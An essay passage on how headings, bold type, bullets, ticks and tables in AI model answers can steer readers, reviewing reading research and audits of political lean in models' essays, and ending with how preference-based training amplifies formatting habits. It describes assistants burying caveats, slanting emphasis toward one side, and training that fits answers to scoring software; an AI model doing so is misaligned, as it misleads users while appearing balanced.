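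Tufte, in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* (2003), analyses the most important slide, which spreads 11 short sentences over six levels of hierarchy. Its title, "Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", sounds reassuring. The statement that the flight conditions were well outside the test data appears near the bottom, in a third-level bullet. The last bullet, one level lower, gives the estimated size of the debris as 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times the 3 cubic inches used in the tests. NASA officials concluded that the shuttle was safe and did not investigate further. It broke up on re-entry, killing all seven people aboard.

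The official investigation found that the slide's headings, arrangement and bullet sizes "served to highlight what management already believed". But it is unclear from this case how much the bullets contributed. The title would have misled people in any format, since the "conservatism" it mentions was about the choice of model, not the likely damage. The investigators also reported that a manager had condensed the presentation into an informal spoken briefing that left out the uncertainties.

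An assistant could bury a caveat in the same way. If the new contract lasts only a year, putting that in an indented bullet under "The new job pays more" would present it as a detail about pay, though for many people it would be the most important fact in the answer.

### What headings do for readers

*Text-Signaling Devices and Their Effects on Reading and Memory Processes* (Lorch, 1989) reviewed the research on headings and found only two clear results. Headings modestly improve memory for a text, and they help people find specific information in the text faster, whether or not they have read it before.

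Headings probably help people remember a text only if it is fairly complex. In *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, Lorch and Lorch (1996) had students read texts with or without headings, overviews and summaries. These signals changed which parts students recalled from a more complex text, but made no difference when the structure was simple. Six sentences about a job may be too simple for headings to help anyone remember them.

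Headings can also affect what readers take a text to be about. In several experiments from the 1970s and 1980s, people read a passage that could fit either of two themes, under a title that named one of them. They remembered more of the content related to that theme. *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing* (Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley, 2012) describes a study in which users of work documents failed to identify the topics that the titles left out. Readers of an answer about the job could likewise miss a mention of the parents if it appeared under the heading "Career and money".

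In another set of experiments that Lemarié and colleagues describe, a title referring to something familiar even led people to "remember" content that was not in the passage. Someone who reads a few bullets under "Risks of moving" might later recall a warning about loneliness that the assistant never gave.

### Headlines that point the wrong way

Newspaper headlines provide stronger evidence because experimenters can change the headline without changing the article. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested headlines that were defensible but emphasised a secondary point. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian students took part in the first experiment.

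5election's *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015), a repost of a New Yorker article by Maria Konnikova, describes a study in which students read factual articles with different headlines. One article reported that burglaries had risen by 0.2% in the past year but fallen by 10% over the decade. Some students saw the headline "Downward trend in burglary rate", and others saw "Number of burglaries going up". On a surprise quiz about the articles, students who had seen misleading headlines scored 46% on average, compared with 58% for the others, but students predicted that crime would fall the following year whichever headline they had seen.

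The opinion articles are more like an assistant's answer to a contested question, because they gave two people's views. One set an expert's case for genetically modified food beside the doubts of a less reliable source, a spokeswoman for the fictional Organic Food Science Australia. Big Think quotes her as saying that the long-term effects on health "remain undetermined". The headline was either "GM foods are safe" or "GM foods may pose long-term health risks". This time the headline affected students' judgment but not their memory. Those who had seen the headline about risks predicted much higher costs to public health.

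A heading may therefore influence readers more when the text below it is balanced than when it plainly contradicts the heading. Konnikova reaches roughly this conclusion and argues that people notice a blatant mismatch and correct for it. This explanation is tentative because the evidence comes from only 51 students and a few articles.

A headline can also affect readers' impression of something it doesn't refer to. In a second experiment, 47 students read crime stories, each with a photograph of one of the people involved. When the headline was about the criminal but the photograph showed the victim, students rated the victim's face more negatively, even though a caption identified the person. Readers might likewise judge a harmless point more negatively if an assistant puts it under the heading "Risks".

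Larger experiments have found smaller effects. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* reports two, with 629 and 1,674 Americans. One article in the second was about air pollution cancelling out the benefits of walking for people over 60. Its exaggerated headline was "Pollution wipes out benefits of exercise, study suggests", and another version was a question. Among people who read a full article, those who saw an exaggerated headline scored 0.19 points lower on a three-question test of its content, and those who saw a question scored 0.26 points lower. In another experiment, 138 American students remembered three articles equally well whether the headlines were accurate or misleading, and a misleading headline skewed their inferences about only one topic, stem cell research.

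These studies compared headlines that made different claims, so they are evidence about the wording of prominent text. They can't show what would happen if an assistant moved a sentence from the middle of a paragraph into the heading.

### The same points under different headings

An answer about the job could list the three reasons to stay, word for word, under any of these headings:

- "Risks" presents them as things that might go wrong, although the cost of moving is certain and the parents' address isn't a hazard.
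- "Trade-offs" presents them as the price of something worth having.
- "Things to plan for" assumes that the reader is going.

The last heading is the friendliest of the three and the most slanted, because its wording implies that the decision has already been made. The headings differ in meaning, so the difference is one of wording as well as layout, whereas making the word "Risks" larger would change only the layout.

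Lemarié and colleagues distinguish headings that only name a topic, such as "Pandas", from headings that state a conclusion, such as "Air Moves Faster across Top of Wing". The headings "Pay" and "The pay makes up for the move" differ in the same way. The second heading states its judgment openly, so a reader can disagree with it. A heading like "Things to plan for" is harder to argue with because it doesn't look like a claim.

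The number of headings can also suggest how much a topic matters. Here are two ways to organise an answer that covers salary, pension, moving costs, promotion, parents and the friend:

| Headings | Headings about money | Money's share of the headings |
|---|---|---|
| Money; Career; Family and friends | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Salary; Pension; Moving costs; Career; Family and friends | 3 of 5 | 60% |

The points are the same in both versions, but a reader who skims the second might think the decision is mostly about money. Partition dependence, the drift towards an even split across categories, would have a similar effect. Unlike splitting a reason to move into several bullets, this split doesn't add points to one side, since the salary and pension favour moving while the moving costs favour staying. It encourages the reader to judge the options by money, which helps whichever option does better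 on that measure. An answer that split "Family and friends" into "Parents", "Friends" and "Weekends" would suit a different set of values.

### Bold text and memory

Bold text is useful when a reader needs one date or warning from a long answer. Lorch's review suggests that it also affects what people remember. The experiments it covers used underlining, colour and capitals instead of bold type, but Lorch saw no good reason to expect different kinds of emphasis to produce different results. People usually remembered emphasised passages better. Their memory for the rest of the text stayed the same or got worse, with a couple of exceptions.

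Bolding one side's points could therefore weaken the other side as well as strengthening the first:

> The new job **pays more** and offers **a better chance of promotion**, and **a close friend** lives in the new city. Your parents live near your present home, your present job is secure, and moving would cost about a month's pay.

A day later, a reader may remember all three reasons to move but only one or two of the three against. Because the paragraph gives each side three points, counting them wouldn't reveal the lean toward moving.

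Bold type can emphasize drawbacks as well as benefits, so which side it helps depends on what the bold words mean. If the only bold words were "about a month's pay", they would draw attention to a drawback of moving.

Assistants often avoid uneven emphasis by starting every bullet with a bold label. The label can still favour a side, as "**Leaving your parents**" does where "**Family**" would be neutral. Emphasis may also stop helping readers when everything is marked. Lorch describes two studies that used different combinations of colour, typeface and underlining to mark four or five kinds of content. Readers of the marked text tended to remember both the marked and the unmarked content less well than readers of plain text did, perhaps because the scheme was too complicated to follow.

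Wording can still emphasize a point after the bold type is removed. *On-line Processing of Summary and Importance Signals in Reading* found that people recalled important information better when the text labelled it as important. "Above all, your present job is secure" favors security over other considerations as much as putting it in bold would.

Uneven emphasis is sometimes right. In Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments, bold red type kept minor side effects from diluting the serious ones. If the new contract bars the reader from working for most other employers in the field, that clause probably deserves bold type, even if nothing on the other side is bold.

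### Ticks, crosses and warning signs

A bullet has no meaning of its own, but a tick usually means that something is good or correct. Putting a tick beside "A close friend lives in the new city" and a cross beside "Moving would cost about a month's pay" adds a judgment to each fact. That is harmless if everybody would agree with the judgments. But a tick beside "The new city is much bigger" would suit someone who likes theatres and annoy someone who likes quiet. With an ordinary bullet, the assistant wouldn't have to decide whether the size is an advantage.

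Ticks can also be ambiguous. In a table comparing the two jobs, a tick in the row for moving costs could mean that there is a cost or that the cost is acceptable. Ticks are clearer in a table comparing phones, where a tick in the row for a headphone socket means only that the phone has one.

Green and red work like ticks and crosses for many readers, but not for all. Chinese stock listings show rising prices in red and falling prices in green. Some people can't tell the two colours apart, and people using text-to-speech software may not know the colour.

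Putting warnings on some items can change how readers judge the items without them. In an experiment with 5,271 people, warnings on false headlines made those headlines look slightly less accurate. They also made headlines without warnings look more accurate than they did to people who saw no warnings. Readers could reasonably have thought that someone had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong. This side effect disappeared when a further experiment marked some true headlines as verified. A single warning triangle in an assistant's answer might similarly lead readers to think that everything else in it is safe, even though the model may not have assessed the rest.

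### Tables

Tufte, a fierce critic of bullets, argues that tables make comparisons easier. A table with *n* cells contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of entries. John Graunt's 1662 table of deaths in London has 1,855 counts, so it allows about 1.7 million comparisons in a single view. Tufte calculates that splitting it into 155 slides of 12 numbers each would leave only 10,230.

Here is the job decision as a table with 12 entries:

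| | Move | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Higher | Lower |
| Chance of promotion | Better | Worse |
| Job security | Not known | Secure |
| Parents | In another city | Nearby |
| Close friend | Nearby | In another city |
| Moving cost | About a month's pay | None |

The table's 12 entries form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. The layout is most helpful for the six pairs that share a row, such as higher pay and lower pay, but readers don't need help deciding which of those is better. The hard question is whether higher pay makes up for living far from one's parents, and the table doesn't help with that because the two entries are in different rows.

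The arrangement probably affects how people compare the options. In 1977 the consumer researchers James Bettman and Pradeep Kakkar gave people the same product information arranged by brand, by attribute or in a grid. People tended to work through it in whatever way the arrangement made easiest. Rows like these encourage a reader to compare pay, then promotion, then security, and perhaps to tally a winner for each. A description of life in the new city followed by one of life at home would encourage the reader to imagine each as a whole.

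Seeing options side by side can also change which attributes matter to people. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the new-looking one, while people who saw both offered more for the one with more entries. A torn cover is obviously bad, but it is hard to tell whether 10,000 entries is a lot without another dictionary to compare.

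In the job decision, a pension contribution of 8% means little to most people until they see it beside one of 5%, while they can judge the value of living near their parents without a comparison. A table may therefore give more weight to numbers that readers would otherwise have ignored. That could improve the decision, since a pension matters a good deal, but it could also exaggerate differences that readers will never notice once they have taken one job and stopped comparing.

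A table also makes its rows look about equally important. The row for the moving cost is as big as the row for the parents, and a row for the length of the lunch break would be too. Writers can put the important rows first, but a table has no natural way to show that one row outweighs the other five.

Conditions also tend to get lost in tables. "You could still see your parents most weekends, unless the new job involves Saturdays" connects family visits to working hours, so it belongs in two rows at once. An assistant might shorten it to "Occasional visits" or leave it out.

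However, this table exposes an omission in the earlier versions of the answer, which described the present job as secure but didn't mention how secure the new one is. Readers can easily miss such an omission in a list of reasons, but in a table it leaves an empty cell. The danger is that a model will write "Less secure" there just to fill the cell.

### What prose can hide

ODPHP's *Display Content Clearly on the Page*, guidance from the US government's office for disease prevention, warns that people with limited literacy skip text that looks difficult, such as long sentences and paragraphs of more than three lines, even when it is important. Such a reader could get only the first reason from a carefully weighed paragraph about the job, while a short list would at least give them all six.

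Prose can also make a weak argument sound better than it is. Shaw and his co-authors offer a model narrative plan in which one goal is to increase completed sales by 50%. The narrative describes new products and a training programme, and they write that readers will then be able to imagine that the sales staff "might well improve their performance by 50%". Nothing in it explains why the figure should be 50% instead of 10%. That flaw is easy to miss, although a manager at 3M said of narrative plans, "If there's a flaw in the logic, it glares right out at you." Readers are more likely to ask where the figure comes from in the bulleted version, where it stands alone.

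Connecting words such as "so" and "since" can make guesses sound like conclusions. The sentence "The new job pays more, so you would be happier there, and since a close friend lives in the new city, you would soon settle in" contains two facts and two guesses. "You would be happier there" would look much more like a guess if it were a separate bullet.

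## Audits of emphasis in assistants' answers

A single answer that opens with the reasons to move is weak evidence of a preference. It would be stronger evidence if an assistant put the same kind of argument first, and gave it the most space, in thousands of answers. Researchers look for such patterns by asking several models the same questions and counting or grading what the models write. Most of these audits are about politics.

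### Measuring the emphasis on each argument

In the most detailed audit, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan set out to measure argument salience. They took their list of the arguments an answer could have made from ArgKP, a public collection covering 28 contested topics, including capital punishment, school uniforms and cannabis. A professional debater wrote its 243 key points, each a brief summary of one argument, such as "The death penalty saves costs to the state". Of these, 127 support the proposal in question and 116 oppose it.

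They turned each topic into a neutral question, such as "Should we abolish capital punishment?", and put it to eight models. Four are closed (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Grok 4), and four are open-weight models, which other people can run themselves (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2). They asked each model every question five times at each of six length settings: up to 50, 100, 150, 200 or 1,000 words, and no limit. Two models refused some of the questions about prostitution and about choosing a child's sex, leaving 6,645 answers to analyse.

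Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each answer asserted each key point on the topic, left it out, or raised it only to dismiss it. For example, an answer dismisses the point that uniforms limit self-expression if it concedes that some people think so and immediately adds that students can express themselves in plenty of other ways. An answer's coverage is the share of the topic's key points that it asserts.

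To find out which arguments a model treats as essential, the researchers used a measure called priority, based on which key points the model kept when its answers had to be short. A point was "core" if the model asserted it in at least three of its five answers at every limit from 50 to 200 words, and "contextual" if it met that threshold at only some of those limits. A "marginal" point appeared at least once but never met the threshold, and an "absent" point never appeared.

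Elaboration is the amount of space an argument gets. The judge sorted the words in each argumentative sentence by the key point they express, and some words express more than one. In "uniforms reduce bullying and improve focus", the word "uniforms" belongs to both arguments, so each gets half of it. The size of argument *a* is:

S(a) = words that express only a + the sum, over the shared spans that express a, of (words in the span ÷ number of arguments it expresses)

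An argument's share of the answer is S(a)/W, where W is the number of words in the whole answer. Suppose a 200-word answer has 30 words that are only about bullying and a 10-word span about both bullying and focus. Then S(a) = 30 + 10/2 = 35, and bullying gets 35/200 = 17.5% of the answer. That is well above the average share for one argument at the 200-word limit, which was between 6% and 12%, depending on the model.

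The shares don't add up to 100% because connecting words, hedges such as "might" and arguments missing from the list count toward W but not toward any argument's size.

The last two measures are position and framing. Position is which side the first argument in an answer supports. Framing here means only whether the answer asserts an argument or dismisses it. The researchers measured how much the split of space between the two sides changed when they counted only asserted arguments.

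Position is the only one of these measures that depends purely on form, since the others also depend on what an answer claims. The framework does not measure the use of headings, bullets or bold type.

### What the eight models emphasised

To combine results from different topics, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan placed the two sides of each debate on two political axes. The social axis runs from libertarian to authoritarian and covers 19 topics, while the economic axis runs from left to right and covers only nine. "Libertarian" here means putting individual freedom above order and tradition, which is different from being liberal in the American sense. The libertarian side favours legal cannabis, homeschooling and the right to own guns.

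Tilt on an axis is positive if the model gives more weight to the libertarian or left arguments, and negative if it gives more to the authoritarian or right ones. The list is slightly uneven, with 89 libertarian key points to 83 authoritarian ones, and 41 on the left to 36 on the right. A model that treated every key point alike would therefore have a tilt of 0.040 on the social axis and 0.063 on the economic one, which the researchers use as a baseline.

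Every model leaned libertarian and left on coverage, priority and elaboration. Only Grok 4 ever fell below the baseline, by 0.048 on economic coverage, which means that its answers still leaned left but by less than the list does. This table gives each model's tilt above the baseline on priority and elaboration, along with how often its answers opened with a libertarian or left argument:

| Model | Priority, social | Priority, economic | Elaboration, social | Elaboration, economic | Opens libertarian | Opens left |
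|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.202 | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.191 | 60.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.322 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.314 | 62.1% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.305 | 0.157 | 0.276 | 0.373 | 67.6% | 61.1% |
| Grok 4 | 0.261 | 0.026 | 0.185 | 0.098 | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.230 | 0.159 | 0.141 | 0.280 | 55.1% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.251 | 0.174 | 0.254 | 0.278 | 66.7% | 55.1% |
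| Kimi K3 | 0.272 | 0.146 | 0.161 | 0.254 | 64.5% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.274 | 0.099 | 0.198 | 0.202 | 65.5% | 58.9% |

On average, the models' choice of which arguments to keep in short answers was more slanted on social questions than on economic ones, while their use of space was more slanted on economic questions.

No model covered more than 58.4% of the key points, even with 1,000 words available. The differences between models at that limit mostly reflect how much they wrote. Claude averaged 881 words and Grok 280, and answers of similar length had similar coverage whichever model wrote them. In the short answers, between 13% and 22% of the key points were core, and between a quarter and a third never appeared. The models with the fewest core points also varied the most from one run to the next, so fewer of their arguments passed the test at every length. A small core therefore doesn't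 necessarily mean that a model is selective in what it includes.

Averaged over the models, 62.5% of answers to social questions opened with a libertarian argument, and 57.3% of answers to economic questions opened with a left-wing one. Some answers then dismissed the argument they had opened with, but this happened more often with authoritarian openings (9.6%) than with libertarian ones (2.0%). On economic questions, the figures were 5.4% for right-wing openings and 2.4% for left-wing ones.

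Dismissals also strengthened the social lean elsewhere in the answers. When the researchers counted only arguments that the answers asserted, the split of space on social questions moved towards the libertarian side for all eight models, by 0.07 on average. On economic questions, it moved left for six models and slightly right for Claude and Grok.

All these figures are averages, and individual answers can show the opposite pattern. One of Grok's answers about the death penalty includes arguments on both sides but dismisses two of those for abolition.

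The models also stated opinions. The judge labelled a sentence editorial if it endorsed a course of action ("Schools should keep uniforms") and structural if it left the decision to others ("It is up to each school to decide"). Editorial sentences made up 10% of the words in Grok's answers and 23% in Qwen's, so readers might not need to infer the models' opinions from the emphasis.

### Other explanations for the lean

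A habit of putting the case for a proposal first, rather than a political preference, could explain the economic result. The left is the side arguing for the proposal on six of the nine economic topics, including subsidies for journalism, space exploration and vocational education. A model that always began with the case for the proposal would therefore open on the left in 67% of its answers on the nine topics, without favouring the left. A weaker version of this habit could easily produce the observed 57.3%. The habit doesn't explain the 62.5% of libertarian openings on social questions, because the libertarian side argues for the proposal on ten of those 19 questions, which would produce only 53%.

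Grok's economic lean may not exist. It was above the baseline on priority and elaboration, but by less than one standard deviation across runs. The rate at which Grok opened on the left was within one standard deviation of 50%, as was Qwen's.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan didn't test how strong the arguments are. One key point against human cloning is that it is unnatural, and one in favour is that it can help people who can't otherwise have a child. A model could give the second more space because it is the stronger argument or because it takes longer to explain. The researchers accept this and say their tilts don't show whether a lean is wrong. The baseline treats all key points as equally important, which makes measurement easier but isn't obviously fair. On nuclear weapons, for instance, the list has two arguments for abolition and one against.

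Because the list is fixed, an answer also gets no credit for an excellent argument that the debater didn't think of. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, two of the models in the audit, assigned the political labels, although the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed and then checked them by hand.

The judging seems fairly reliable. Two annotators independently checked 200 of the judge's decisions about whether an answer asserted, dismissed or omitted a key point. The judge agreed with one annotator on 93.5% and with the other on 93%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 90.5%. Dismissals were the hardest to identify. The judge agreed with the two annotators on 80% and 82% of these, and they agreed with each other on 78%. Each annotator also approved the judge's sorting of words in about 88% of sentences, but this was an easier test because they were checking labels the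 judge had already assigned.

The audit measures only text, so it can't show whether readers noticed the lean. The closed models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released newer ones. The prompts asked for an essay at a ninth-grade reading level, with no title and no first person, and an assistant may write differently when answering an ordinary chat question.

### Comparing answers to opposite requests

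Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an audit that compares two answers instead of the two sides of one answer. It uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite political positions, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. A grader decides whether the model helped equally well with both. Only this audit's criteria mention bullets. They call for a low even-handedness score when the model defends one position in "three detailed paragraphs" but gives the other "only bullet points."

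Anthropic ran 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. They included requests for persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and these were the scores:

| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

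The Claude models, Grok and Llama had their companies' standing instructions, but GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic has found that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness.

Anthropic used a Claude model to grade other Claude models, which could bias the results, so it repeated part of the grading with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual even-handedness judgments and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%. In a similar exercise, agreement among human graders was 85%. The higher agreement between models doesn't mean they were more accurate than people, since two models could make the same mistakes.

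An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. A manual review of these cases found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when both were helpful but differed in depth, evidence and "structural presentation", while Claude marked such pairs down. The graders had the same instructions, so they evidently gave presentation different weight, and a model's score depends partly on which one grades it.

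The published score also combines depth, engagement, evidence and presentation in one number, so readers can't tell from Llama's 66% how often, if ever, bullets were the problem. Anthropic acknowledges a trade-off in choosing what to count. A grader that checked only length would miss persuasive wording, while one that required "although" in the same place in both answers would fail nearly every pair.

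A user normally sees only one answer from each pair. Someone who asks for the case for the Republican policy and gets four thin bullet points can't tell that the opposite request would have produced three good paragraphs. The imbalance is unfair to that person, but it isn't an implicit value judgment that they could infer from the answer. A model could also respond equally well to both requests and still lean politically when asked a neutral question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 did very well on the paired prompts, but both leaned libertarian in the essays that Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan collected.

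Newer Claude models have similar scores. According to *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% for political neutrality in April 2026 and Opus 4.7 95%. With so many models this close to the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish them very well.

### Grading one answer for bias

The grader in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores single answers. The evaluation has about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, and the wording ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question about young mothers is "Are young moms happy?". In the charged conservative version, the question is why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse.

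The grader, GPT-5 thinking, checks for five kinds of bias. One of them, asymmetric coverage, is close to this section's subject. It means emphasising one perspective or omitting others when several are legitimate and the user hasn't asked for only one side. An answer to "give me the best case for school uniforms", for example, should be one-sided. The other four are presenting political opinions as the model's own, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's viewpoint, and refusing to answer without good reason.

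Answers get a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models score about 30% lower than their predecessors. The sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero. Asymmetric coverage was one of the three most common kinds of bias, along with personal opinions and amplifying the user's slant. Bias appeared mainly in response to charged questions, and charged liberal ones had the strongest effect.

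OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users show signs of political bias. That figure covers all answers, including recipes and computer code, so it reflects both how rarely people ask slanted political questions and how well the model handles them.

GPT-4o did much worse in the essay audit, where its use of space leaned more strongly than any other model's on both axes. Both results could be right, because a grader who reads one answer can notice an omission or a sneer but has no reason to object to a balanced essay that opens with a libertarian argument. The lean is visible only across many essays, 68% of which open that way. A person who asks an assistant one political question a month would therefore probably never notice it.

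Asymmetric coverage also groups omission and emphasis together. An answer that omits the case for uniforms and one that gives it only a final half-sentence could both score badly, and a reader couldn't tell from the score which had happened.

### Whether people find their own view in an answer

Counting key points assumes that an answer represents a view if it includes the view's main argument, but people who hold the view may disagree. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether answers represented their views. The title refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that people regard as reasonable to express in public.

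Researchers recruited a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words and voted on other participants' statements. Participants also read answers from eight models and rated how well each represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. They counted a model's answer as covering a group's view if the group's average rating of that answer was at least 4.

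The score for a question is the number of views covered divided by the number of views found. On gun control, participants fell into six groups. An answer that satisfied only two of them, the people who wanted stricter laws and a group with a mixed position, would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights each view by how many people hold it. Those two groups made up about 61% and 5% of participants, so the weighted score would be 0.66.

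The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 across all the questions. Even the best answers from all eight models combined would have scored only 0.69. A hypothetical model that represented just the largest group on every question would get a weighted score of 0.524, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. The researchers suggest that people in a large group may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which makes it harder for the group's average to reach 4.

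These ratings could reflect form as well as content. Someone might give an answer a 2 because it mentions their view in one line at the end, although a checklist would count the view as present. But they might also give it a 2 because the line describes their view badly, and the study didn't ask for reasons.

An answer that covers more views doesn't necessarily look more neutral. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their coverage scores with an earlier study of how politically slanted people find models' answers. (Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats in that study perceived a lean to the left.) Across the seven models and 15 questions in both studies, models that covered more views tended to look slightly more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and the slant scores, though seven models are too few to be sure of the pattern. A bland answer in the middle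 could look neutral while representing hardly anybody. Stray and colleagues measured approval of their balanced political answers, which is different from both coverage and perceived neutrality.

Coverage can also depend on what the user has said. *PluralEval*, the method in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, checks models' answers against claims taken from real discussions. Models covered fewer of the claims once a user had revealed a belief. An audit that uses only neutral questions would not detect this drop in coverage.

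Longer lists of views are not always better, either. Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* that an answer can be diverse because it includes views that the relevant people don't hold. A list of seven views may look thorough even if the model made up three of them.

Training a model to cover more perspectives can also affect the layout of its answers. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for covering the perspectives on a reference list without repeating themselves. They added a small reward for putting each perspective on its own line, with a name and an explanation, and ending with a summary. They fixed the layout because the software that matched perspectives to the list was less reliable when an answer mixed bullets with ordinary text. The average coverage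 score of one model with three billion parameters rose from 16.6 to 46.7. Readers were meant to see the summary, but an assistant trained this way could learn to give every view one line because that suits the scoring software, whether or not the views deserve equal treatment.

### Essays with the same shape

If a model organises nearly every answer in the same way, that structure reveals little about its view of any particular question. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how uniform models' essays are by comparing them with essays by people. The human essays came from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 61 forums in the *Boston Review*, where several invited writers answered each question. Five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) wrote essays on the same questions.

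The researchers used another model to label what each paragraph does, for example whether it states a thesis, supports it, concedes a point or makes a proposal. The models' essays were more likely than the human ones to open with a thesis, go on to support it and end with a proposal. This is what followed a paragraph of support:

| | People, *New York Times* | Models, *New York Times* | People, *Boston Review* | Models, *Boston Review* |
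|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

This changed only a little when the models were asked for essays that differed as much as possible, including in how the argument flowed, or for essays written from the perspective of a particular human contributor.

A reader of a model's essay on the job question might take the closing proposal as a sign that the evidence favors a particular conclusion, even though the model tends to end essays on any subject with a proposal.

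The content was even more uniform than the structure. In the newspaper debates, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced essays arguing that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others wrote about advertising, religious ritual or differences between cultures. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. A reader who consulted several assistants might therefore mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

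The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because an editor who invites several people to a debate presumably wants them to disagree, and nobody chose the models for that reason. When Kim and colleagues asked for diverse essays, Gemini's main arguments were unique more often than the human writers' were, but a typical model still missed about half of the arguments people had made.

Automatic evaluators, including some trained on human preferences, favoured the common arguments over the unique ones. When a person and a model made the same main argument, five of the six evaluators also strongly favoured the model's essay. The paired essays differed in supporting points, wording and structure, so it is unclear how much structure contributed to that result.

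### Each model's habits with Markdown

Models differ a lot in how they use bold type, headings and bullets. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) took answers from five models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3), replaced all the text with "xxx" and kept only the Markdown. They then trained a program to identify which model had written each answer. It was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

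The researchers counted formatting marks and found that many of Claude's answers had no bold type or headings, whereas the other models used them more often. ChatGPT tended to bold the key phrase of each numbered point, while Claude tended to use plain numbers and bullets. In a pair of answers about marketing, both models began with the advice "Deliver Exceptional Service". ChatGPT explained it in full sentences, and Claude listed a few short bullets under it.

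These particular habits are probably out of date. In more recent counts, Gao and colleagues also found differences between models, though not in Markdown alone. Readers probably don't know their assistant's habits. Someone who switches from an assistant that bolds every key phrase to one that rarely uses bold might think the second treats nothing as especially important. If the second does bold one warning, that is better evidence of its priorities than any of the first one's bold phrases are of the first's.

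None of these audits measures which side of a contested question gets the formatting. Sun and colleagues counted bold phrases without recording their content, and Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan recorded which argument each word belongs to but not whether it was bold. Combining the two methods would be fairly simple. For each argument, an auditor could divide the number of bold words by S(a) and compare the results for the two sides over many ordinary chat answers. No existing score would detect the lean in formatting if an assistant bolded 10% of the words for one side and 2% for the other.

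## Why assistants format as they do

Companies train assistants partly on preference ratings, which are judgments by people or models about which of two answers is better. If the judges tend to choose longer answers with more bold type, training makes the assistant write that way, even when the question doesn't call for it.

### From ratings to habits

The process starts with pairs of answers to the same request. A person or a model picks the better answer in each pair, and the company uses the choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. A standard formula called the Bradley–Terry model relates the scores to the chance of winning:

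P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Answers with equal scores each win half the time. If raters see many pairs that differ only in bold type and choose the bold version 55% of the time, the reward model should learn to score bold versions about 0.2 higher.

Next, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the features of high-scoring answers more common. Because training aims for a high score, it doesn't preserve the proportions in the ratings, and a mild taste among raters can become a strong habit. Developers limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the odds that an answer has bold type end up as:

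new odds = old odds × e^(d/β)

Here d is the difference in score between the two versions and β is the strength of the penalty. If half of the assistant's answers had bold type before training and β is 0.1, the formula gives:

| Raters who prefer the bold version | Answers with bold type after training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 70% | over 99.9% |

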